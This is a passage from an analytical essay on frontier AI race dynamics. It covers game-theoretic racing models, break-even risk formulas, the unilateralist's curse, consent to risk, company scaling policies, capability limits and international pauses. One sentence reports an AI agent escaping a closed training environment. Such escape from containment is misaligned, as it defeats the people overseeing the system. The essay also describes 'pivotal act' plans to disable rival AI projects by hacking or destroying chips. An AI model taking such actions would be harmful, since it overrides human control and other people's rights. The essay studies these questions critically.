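- If the chance that the rival is willing to stop is below about 9 percent, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, willing firms can stop together if each expects the other to, but racing until disaster is also stable.
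- Above 17 percent, endless racing between two willing firms becomes less likely as trust grows. If each thinks there is an even chance that the other is willing, the probability is at most about 4 percent.

These thresholds are low because a safe stop is worth more than eight times as much to a firm as racing until disaster. Firms that valued the race more highly would need more trust.

Improving monitoring can prevent willing firms from stopping, until it improves enough to make stopping possible again. Suppose the chance that the rival is willing to stop is just over 8 percent. If the average monitoring delay is more than about 28 months, willing firms can stop together. Between 28 and 7 months, they race until disaster in every equilibrium. Below 7 months, they can stop if one firm goes first.

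When news of a rival's actions travels slowly, a firm that keeps racing until it can confirm its rival has stopped runs a large risk. Faster news lowers that risk, so each firm waits for the other to stop and neither does. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news is faster still, because a rival willing to stop will then soon follow.

Tan expects good monitoring to fail at a different stage. Early on, it shows a leader that its rival is far behind, so the leader can take its time. Near the end, monitoring may show the rival that it is about to lose, and the rival may deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

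In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can eliminate the danger by stopping development, which real companies may not be able to do. If existing systems stayed dangerous after development ended, only an increase in risk would restrain the firms, however severe the existing risk was. Firms already facing a high background risk would also have less future profit to protect.

### Progress that rivals can't see

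*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same economists, studies a different kind of delay. Firms can slow down and speed up again, but rivals see a model only when the firm deploys it. A firm that breaks a shared safe pace can race unseen during that delay. When the rival finds out and starts racing too, the cheating firm keeps the lead it built.

Suppose safety research advances at half the top speed of development. A year of development at full speed raises a firm's profits by about 20 percent and lowers its rival's by about 10, firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year, and getting ahead of safety research carries a constant yearly risk of disaster. The paper's formulas then give these limits:

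| Yearly risk of disaster | Longest delay at which both firms can keep to the safe pace |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None |
| 5.5% | About 1 year |
| 6% | About 2 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

A gap of several months between internal and public models therefore matters most when the danger is moderate. Firms can shorten the gap by revealing internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company.

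Greater danger makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model but has no effect on the choice to go first in Tan's. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can reduce the danger by holding back, because the rival may respond, whereas Tan's countries face a rival that deploys anyway. How much the fear of catastrophe restrains a race therefore depends largely on whether each side thinks its restraint would change what the other does.

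### Announcing the bar

Rivals can learn about h from a developer's public policy on residual risk. Suppose a rival has the same 40 percent starting risk and 15 percent monthly progress, and thinks the developer's system would carry a 50 percent risk. If the developer announces that it will launch at 30 percent, the rival can calculate that the launch is less than two months away. Treating that as the average wait, the rival raises the risk it will accept to 39 percent and launches almost immediately. If the developer instead announces a 5 percent threshold, the expected wait is about 14 months and the rival will accept only 16 percent.

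A developer that accepts a high risk because rivals are close may therefore bring them closer. The break-even formula omits this effect because it holds h fixed. If h rises with the announced bar, the best bar to announce is lower than the one the formula gives. Announcing a lower bar helps only if rivals believe it, so a developer that would obviously abandon a strict policy under pressure gains little from publishing one.

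Openness about tests may lower h in several ways. A failed test shows rivals that the developer is not about to launch. It may also reveal a flaw that their own systems share. Evidence about both systems can correct each side's belief that the other is the reckless one, and this belief drives the saviour premium.

But the same report could raise h by showing that the system is very capable, or that it has passed its tests and a launch is near. Armstrong and colleagues warn about sharing information on capabilities, so their warning doesn't apply directly to evidence of danger. A developer might lower h most by publishing its failures, the results it would require before launching, and evidence that it is sticking to those requirements, while being more careful with details that would help a rival catch up or persuade the rival to rush.

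Openness also has a limited effect if rivals still gain from moving faster. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the danger. Each company gets the full benefit of its own speed but counts only part of the danger it adds. In Gan's earlier scenario, a common limit on the share of computing power spent on capability research would lengthen development from 18 months to 69 months and cut the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

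Requiring every company to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, without limiting speed, lowers the risk only to about 54 percent. Audits can likewise make development safer without slowing the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster. These numbers partly reflect an assumption, since Gan sets the strength of competition so that the companies choose the assumed racing speed. The distinction between safety effort and the incentive to hurry doesn't depend on that setting.

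If every company immediately published everything it learned about capabilities, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the common pace. But real companies publish late and selectively, and foreign rivals can use what they publish, so partial openness might mainly help followers.

### A rival that would not slow down

Some rivals may be like Fudenberg and Koh's type that never stops. A government might think that losing the race would mean losing its independence, or a company's leaders might not believe in the danger at all. Restraint then does not change h, and the ordinary break-even formula applies. The argument for a decisive intervention is also strongest in this case.

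The developer usually can't be sure which kind of rival it faces. Suppose h is 10 percent a month and R is 50 percent, and the developer's system again starts at 40 percent and improves by 15 percent a month. If h is fixed, the best bar is 20 percent, which gives a 69 percent chance of success. Suppose also that a public commitment to a 12.5 percent bar would halve h if the rival is responsive and leave h unchanged if it isn't. With the commitment, the chance of success is 75 percent against a responsive rival and 67 percent against an unresponsive one. The commitment is worth making if the chance that the rival would respond is more than about 20 percent.

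Being wrong would do little harm here, but an extreme commitment would be riskier. With a bar of 1 percent, the chance of success would be only 64 percent even if the rival responded, and 54 percent if it didn't.

Many rivals probably fall between the two types. In Gan's model, when one company adopts the pace that would be best for all three, the others slow down only partway, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. Their response also depends on how the prize is divided, and in some cases they might not reinforce the first company's restraint at all. A rival also has a reason to look less responsive than it is, because a developer that thinks restraint is useless may give up on overtaking it safely and offer concessions instead.

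### Spending a lead on safety

A developer that is clearly ahead can pause without anyone else's agreement. Armstrong and colleagues' formula for this case, s = Δ / e, sets the leader's safety (s) equal to its lead (Δ) divided by enmity (e), so the same lead allows more safety when enmity is low. Bostrom thinks such a pause is less likely than a government ban to push work into military projects or lead people to abandon superintelligence permanently. The pause could also coincide with the burst of safety progress he expects once a powerful system exists, and even a lead of a few months might cover the fastest part of that burst.

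The leader controls only its own launch, so its pause can keep a system like its own out of use only until a competitor catches up. Even if that competitor also agrees to pause, the next company to catch up would have to agree too. If each of three competitors independently had a 70 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all three would agree would be about 34 percent.

In early 2026, Bostrom thought it was unclear who was ahead. Companies that are tied have no lead that would let them pause, and a company that wrongly thinks it is behind may hurry when it could have paused. A leader that plans to test until just before its lead runs out also faces the sprint that Tan describes, because its rival may launch early when it sees that the leader is nearly ready.

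## Who may accept the risk on everyone's behalf

A surgeon who correctly judges that an operation would improve a patient's chances still needs the patient's permission. Likewise, a developer might have no right to carry out an intervention even if it would lower the total risk. In the earlier worked example, the best plan cuts the world's risk of catastrophe from 50 to about 25 percent. But a single company chooses that plan, using its own estimates, without asking the about eight billion other people whose lives are at stake.

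### When the most optimistic actor decides

One reason to distrust such a choice is statistical. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several actors who can each take a step that affects everyone. Each cares only about the common good and acts if it judges that the step would do more good than harm. Since it takes only one actor to go ahead, the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is usually too high even when all the estimates are honest. This problem, the unilateralist's curse, arises even without the bias towards acting first that worried Karnofsky.

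Suppose five developers could each carry out an intervention that would in fact do harm, and each has a 10 percent chance of misjudging it as good. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent, so there is a 41 percent chance that someone acts. With N actors who each have a probability p of making this mistake, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)^N

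With twenty actors, it would be 88 percent.

AI developers' errors may not be independent. If all five rely on the same flawed safety test, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken intervention falls back towards 10 percent. But then asking the others for a second opinion doesn't help much.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat may be a historical example. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the American-led Manhattan Project because he had come to think he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether he was wrong to speak.

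### Restraining the optimist

Their remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which actors in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse. Actors can start by pooling their evidence and reasoning. If they still disagree, each can correct its own estimate by asking what the step would be worth if every other actor had judged it less favourably. In one of the paper's examples, steps are as likely to be harmful as beneficial, and the typical error in an estimate is 1. A lone actor should then act on any positive estimate, but two actors should each require an estimate of at least 0.54, and four should each require at least 1. As *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* points out, whether the curse afflicts actors therefore depends on how they reason.

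Actors can also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a law, an institution or a vote. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms). They kept to the moratorium until a conference at Asilomar produced safety guidelines the following February.

The table compares four decision rules for five actors who each have an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, whether the step is harmful or beneficial.

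| Rule | Chance that a harmful step goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial step doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act | 41% | 0.001% |
| One chosen actor decides | 10% | 10% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Giving everyone a veto reverses the unilateralist's curse instead of removing it, though it may look like the most cautious rule. One party's misjudgment can then block a beneficial action. An agreed pause has this weakness if it needs every developer to join, because one developer that wrongly thinks the pause is harmful can prevent it.

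These remedies work less well when everyone holding back is dangerous. The thresholds of 0.54 and 1 are based on the assumption that acting is, on average, no better than doing nothing. If doing nothing leaves a rival free to launch an unsafe system, more interventions are worth carrying out, and the same thresholds block more of the good ones.

A vote also takes time. Suppose the developer in the worked example reaches its 12.5 percent bar and then spends three months consulting others. Its chance of success falls by about five percentage points if safety work stops in the meantime, but by only about one point if the work continues. Consulting early, alongside testing, could add very little delay, but it would still reveal to everyone involved that an intervention was coming.

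A vote restrains only those who respect the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries that can each alter the world's climate. One of them wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the outcome. A rival AI developer might do the same. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who judged the technology too dangerous to develop. For AI, that would exclude the most cautious companies and most of the world's governments.

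*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the principle, and quotes a concession to that effect from the paper that proposed it. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War that most of his colleagues would presumably have voted to keep secret. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that the curse may once have usefully offset too much deference to authority. History is also weak evidence about a step that could cause extinction, because nobody would have survived to record a fatal mistake.

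### Actors with more to lose than humanity

The actors in these examples care only about the common good. An actor that also fears its own defeat will accept more risk. Binder's self-interested government, for example, would accept a risk of up to 9 percent, compared with 1 percent for humanity as a whole.

The same happens in a race. Let d be how bad the developer considers losing to a rival whose AI turns out to be safe, as a fraction of how bad it considers a catastrophe. The break-even risk then becomes

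q* = h(R + (1 − R)d) / (a + h)

In the worked example, a developer that thinks defeat is as bad as extinction (d = 1) sets its bar for acceptable misalignment risk at 25 percent instead of 12.5. It acts after three months instead of nearly eight, and the world's total risk rises from 25 to 29 percent.

The conflict is much sharper when the rival is fairly safe. If R is 10 percent, the bar that is best for humanity drops to 2.5 percent, but this developer's own bar stays at 25 percent. If the developer follows that bar, the total risk is 23 percent, compared with 7 percent under the best plan and 10 percent if it never acts.

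This is why Binder warned that spreading safety techniques can increase total risk. Whether it does depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a published technique cuts the launch risk from 12 to 5 percent, and the government launches. If its own safety work would have cut the risk by a tenth each year, it would have reached its 9 percent limit and launched in under three years anyway, so the technique made the world safer. The technique does harm if the government would otherwise have waited much longer, perhaps long enough for a more careful developer to launch at a 1 percent risk.

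### Imposing a risk without consent

Even a developer that gives everyone's interests equal weight exposes people to a danger they haven't agreed to. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003) that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk, though other considerations can override it. An absolute right would forbid driving, since every driver endangers pedestrians. Hansson allows exposure if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Driving can qualify because people who accept danger from other drivers may also drive, and nearly everyone benefits from the roads.

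Hansson's test requires that each exposed person be better off. This is stricter than expected-value reasoning, which lets a large gain for some people outweigh a risk to others.

A farmer in a country with no AI industry will gain neither money nor power, whichever company wins. If the figures in the worked example are right, the intervention still benefits her, because it cuts her risk of catastrophe from 50 to 25 percent. But if R is 10 percent and the developer fears defeat as much as extinction, her risk rises from 10 to 23 percent, and she gets nothing in return.

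The arrangement is harder to defend as fair. Everyone shares the danger, while the developer's owners and government would probably get most of the power and profit. The developer could promise the farmer a share of the benefits in advance, but it could not compensate her if its AI killed her. Unlike the risks drivers impose on each other, this one isn't reciprocal, because she has no comparable way to endanger the developer. In later work with Hélène Hermansson, Hansson also asks whether those who make the decision benefit from other people's exposure to the risk, as a developer in a race plainly would.

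The farmer also has no say. The developer can't consult the whole public without alerting the rivals it plans to stop, and it can't consult people who haven't been born. Yet if everyone had to consent, any one of eight billion people could block an intervention that would protect all the others. The farmer also didn't agree to the risk from the rival, which she will face if the developer doesn't intervene.

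Approval by a body that answers to the people exposed to the risk would be more practical than unanimous consent. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case where two of three capable actors favour a step but almost all of the millions affected oppose it. They think it might be morally better to let everyone affected vote, but they don't settle who should get a vote.

### Critch's objection to planning a pivotal act

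In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Critch argues that an AI company does damage long before any launch, merely by planning to shut down all other projects by force. His examples include hacking competitors, destroying their chips with tiny robots, running mass media campaigns against them, and making threats.

Such a company has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as adversaries. Critch expects them to distrust outside partners and, as the team grows, each other. Once they have a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before competitors can stop them or defend themselves. Competitors who hear of the plan, perhaps from former staff, may fear for their own safety and take more risks to get ahead. In the worked example, if the plan doubled the rival hazard to 10 percent a month, the best achievable chance of success would fall from 75 to 69 percent before the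 developer acted.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that the company's own chief executive should worry about such employees. Someone who would override other people's rights for the greater good might also leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

Critch agrees that if the world lets other AGI projects keep running, one of them will probably cause human extinction. He also wants humanity to have devices that can disable computer hardware in an emergency, such as an AI loose on the internet. But he objects to AI developers planning to build these devices themselves. He argues that a developer will probably have surprising capabilities to demonstrate before it has AGI, and could use those demonstrations to persuade influential outsiders to help with regulation.

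One commenter replied that supporters of pivotal acts mostly picture a world where other institutions don't share their concern, and that saying the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if you can't persuade it to care. This commenter accepted Critch's points about the harm done by advocating aggressive action, but thought the real disagreement was over whether outsiders can be persuaded. Another asked why other projects would have to stop, since a leading developer with safe AI could protect people through vaccines, deterrence and help with coordination. That commenter later conceded that less cautious projects might overtake a leader that spent time on safety.

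Critch sketched an alternative, an "AI immune system", in which many states and companies make the internet more secure and install devices that disable any hardware running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He argued that such a plan sounds less frightening than burning all GPUs only because it is vague.

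His questions show that involving many institutions doesn't get the consent of those who refuse. Involving them does help with the unilateralist's curse, because more people can check the estimates before anyone acts. That benefit depends on having enough time and on the institutions taking the danger seriously, which Critch's critics doubt.

### What the public says it would accept

A 2025 survey of 933 Australians is the most direct evidence of how much risk people would tolerate. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 80 percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. A majority would support even a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years.

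Noetel, who worked on the survey, paraphrases its questions, and different wording might have produced different answers. Still, a 1 percent limit is far stricter than the one in Bostrom's go/no-go model, where a 33 percent risk of death would be acceptable for 20 extra years of life. Respondents may have set a stricter limit because they care about future generations, dislike large gambles or doubt that the benefits would arrive.

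American polls show how much the format of a question matters. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels in June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. In the survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 8 percent disagreed. But people tend to agree with statements in polls. When respondents had to choose between two policies, they preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21 percent.

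The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 US adults from September and October 2025. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI. According to the full results in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as far better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, with both enormous benefits and extreme risks. Then 64 percent said either that nobody should ever develop such AI (30 percent) or that developers should first confirm they can control it and make it safe. Only 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible.

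These opinions may not be firm. In The Argument's (2026) poll of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. In Australia, the share of people who think AI's risks to society outweigh its benefits rose from 52 percent in 2024 to 64 percent in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026).

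Respondents to these questions did not have to choose between one developer's AI and a more dangerous rival's. Someone who would refuse to take a 1 percent risk for a better life could consistently accept a 12.5 percent risk to escape a 50 percent one. Americans and Australians also make up less than 5 percent of the people who would bear the risk.

The polls are more informative about whom people trust with the decision. In Noetel's survey, only 23 percent trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe. In Bryson Gillette's poll, respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to determine whether and how to develop superhuman AI, and the companies building it came fourth.

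## Fixed risk limits and limits that depend on competitors

If people don't trust AI companies to weigh these risks, a government could set a limit in advance, or the companies could set one for themselves. An absolute limit caps the risk from a company's systems regardless of what others do, even if a rival is about to launch something worse. A marginal limit caps only the risk that a company adds to what other developers would cause anyway.

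The break-even rule is closer to a marginal limit, because it depends on the rival. In the worked example, it allows a 12.5 percent risk only because the rival's system carries a 50 percent risk. Under an absolute limit of 1 percent, the developer would have to keep testing for about two years, however close the rival was.

### How small additions make a large risk

Suppose three companies each release a system with an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. If one company held back, the total would still be 19 percent, so each company adds about 8 percentage points. If each system has a risk of q, each company adds q(1 − q)² to the total.

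| Risk of each system | Total risk from all three | What each company adds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 4.5 points |
| 10% | 27% | 8.1 points |
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 99% | 3.2 points |

A marginal limit of 5 points would stop these companies if each had a 10 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, but would let them all go ahead if each had an 80 percent risk, when catastrophe is almost certain. At 80 percent, each company could truthfully say that stopping alone would lower the total risk by only 3 points, even though stopping together would lower it by 99.

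The result is more extreme if the systems share a flaw. Suppose all three companies use the same training method, which has a 30 percent chance of making all their systems dangerous. The total risk is 30 percent, but no single company adds to it, because if the method is flawed, the other two would cause the catastrophe anyway.

If a company can't influence its competitors, the marginal figure correctly measures what stopping alone would achieve. But it doesn't show whether the total risk is acceptable, and it is the wrong figure if competitors would slow down in response.

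### OpenAI's competitor clause

The best-known company policies govern the ordinary development and release of AI models. They show how companies treat a safety limit when a competitor ignores it, but they don't set an acceptable level of risk for using an AI to stop rivals.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) aims to prevent severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is far less than a catastrophe in the sense used here. The framework sets two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework gives no numerical limit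 on risk.

A clause headed "Marginal risk" allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer produces a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

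The clause drew criticism when it appeared, as Fortune (2025) reported. Its logic works better for misuse than for misalignment. If anyone can download a rival's model and get help with a biological weapon, a would-be attacker gains little from also getting past OpenAI's safeguards. But a misaligned AI that might escape adds to the chance of disaster even if a rival already has one.

OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions hold. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and it already considers other companies' releases when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI also doesn't define a "meaningful" increase, so several companies with similar clauses could each pass the test while the total risk rose.

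The clause applies only after a competitor has acted, so a company that fears a dangerous launch next month can't use it to justify going first. But a decisive intervention is of little use unless it comes before the rival's launch.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set something closer to an absolute limit. It committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. According to Semafor, Anthropic had to stop training a model that crossed a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. The third version of the policy dropped that pledge.

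Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Second, governments had moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found that security against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably need government help.

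The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. An executive quoted by Semafor said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

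In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research group GovAI describes its initial reaction as "rather negative", but points out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards already in place. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless.

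Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that compliance was easy, which would have defeated their purpose. That is a fair reason to prefer an honest revision to a commitment kept in name only, but it doesn't answer the critics' point about credibility. A commitment is most useful when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it reached that point. Rivals will take that into account when deciding whether to believe the next announced limit.

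The new policy still contains two promises to delay. Both apply to models that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
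- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

The break-even formula also sets a low limit on acceptable risk in these cases, because the rival hazard h is small in the first and the rival risk R is small in the second. The promises don't cover a competitor that is both close and careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but it doesn't commit to doing so. The formula also allows more risk in that case, but it still sets a limit, which is 20 percent in the worked example with h at 10 percent a month and R at 50 percent.

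The policy guards against some abuses of marginal reasoning. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution is small. In the three-company example, it would have to report the danger of the 80 percent system as well as the 3 points it adds. If a marginal argument is a major reason for going ahead, the company must publish a comparison with its competitors and get approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Otherwise the chief executive and one other officer decide.

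Outside review is required when the trust requests it, or when a risk report covers models above the research threshold and leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them. They see a nearly complete report and publish their comments, although a review that the trust requests may be private.

Even a reviewer with good access may not be able to show the public much. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate worry in a race, but outsiders then have to trust METR instead of checking its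 reasoning.

### One percent a month

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI research. The AI Futures Project responded in August with four tentative proposals for rules that the United States could adopt alone.

The simplest proposal is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A second would reserve, for example, 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish. The publication requirement is meant to help with enforcement, because an inspector may be unable to tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable. A company has little reason to disguise capabilities work as safety research if its competitors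 will see the results. A third proposal would let companies use only older models to help with AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier.

The fourth is an absolute limit on risk. The group's example is that each company must incur less than a 1 percent existential risk per month. If a company stays exactly at that limit for a year, the chance of catastrophe is

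1 − 0.99¹² = 11.4 percent

With three companies at the limit and independent risks, the total for the year is 30 percent.

The group worked backwards to its figure from the scenario that Gan borrowed, in which racing takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk, and good regulation reduces that risk to about 40 percent. If three companies each imposed a risk of 1 percent a month for 18 months, the total risk would be 42 percent. But the regulation is supposed to slow development. If the same stage took 30 months, the total would be 60 percent, and keeping it to 40 percent would require an average limit of about 0.6 percent a month per company.

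The group calls its own threshold of a one percent risk per month "enormously high". American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group's threshold is about 14,000 times that hourly rate, for an accident that could disempower or kill everyone. The group doubts that companies could easily meet even this limit during a period of very rapid progress.

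Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the regulator would take a weighted average. Suppose the limit is 1 percent a month and three assessors with equal weight put a company's monthly risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 2.5 percent. The average is just over the limit, so the company has to change its plans, although two of the three assessors think it is well within the limit. A year without a catastrophe would be little evidence of who was right, because a company with a true risk of 3 percent a month would have a 69 percent chance of such a year, compared with 89 percent for a company at the limit.

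The AI Futures Project raises several of these difficulties itself. Companies would press assessors for lower risk estimates, a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked, and bias would be hard to prove. Shares of computing power are easier to check. The group still thinks a well-run risk limit would be best, because it rewards whatever reduces danger, such as withdrawing a model caught misbehaving. Fixed shares of computing power would also provide most of their extra time early on, when the AI is weaker and the time is less valuable.

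The limit is absolute for each American company but not for the country. The group would tighten it if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China sped up. By its estimate, China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so the policy can gain roughly that much time. If a Chinese competitor was about to take the lead, the United States could speed up again, loosening the risk limit when competitive pressure was greatest.

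*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also thinks America's advantage leaves room to slow down somewhat and take reasonable precautions, and that there are other ways to hold China back. Amodei wants a law requiring risk assessments, evaluators embedded in the companies, and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz accepts the point about China, but considers even the standards of the company that hopes to lead by example "woefully inadequate".

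### Limits on capability

Because risk is hard to measure, a limit could instead apply to something measurable. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a score that falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Pachocki believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

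On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but only after a company had shown that its safeguards were sufficient for the next step. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The education researcher Downes (2026), in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That will be true if companies decide as they go along what they must show before a limit loosens, but a requirement fixed in advance could delay a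 launch.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers the score an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of a modern model's ability comes from a second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing tasks well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability.

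A limit on the first stage would therefore push companies to do more of the second, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods, then jump ahead when the limit moved. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that companies could also game the score, for example by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and look weaker than it was. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still think a perplexity limit would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing down, and harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety argument.

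Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures from inside the company. None of these figures is a probability of catastrophe, so someone would still have to decide what level of each is safe enough.

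A capability limit could make a decisive intervention unnecessary. If every developer stayed below it, none would have an AI dangerous enough to need stopping, or powerful enough to stop the others. But a company that obeyed the limit while a rival secretly exceeded it would be worse off than with no agreement. Holding back alone can also put a company at a disadvantage. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment.

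### Agreements that would remove the rival

International agreements try to reduce the danger from rivals, so that nobody has to choose between launching an unsafe AI and letting an unsafe rival go first. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends, describes one such agreement. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They require companies to publish their AI research, and they convert data centres so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. The AI Futures Project also proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", because a long agreement leaves both sides with large stocks of AI chips, which either could use to race ahead suddenly if the agreement broke down.

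Others want a complete halt. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, proposed an agreement to stop progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train AI, track AI chips, and ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made violations harder to detect. The researchers thought the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it then, but acknowledged that the political will didn't exist and that further AI progress could make it less effective.

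Supporters of such agreements can point out that training the strongest models takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide. The main worry is that training may not always need them. One reader of *Plan A* argued that researchers will probably discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that everyone would then have access to it through open publication. Others answered that the plan includes serious attempts to slow such discoveries, and one estimated that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. If that estimate is right, controlling the chips also slows the search for more efficient methods.

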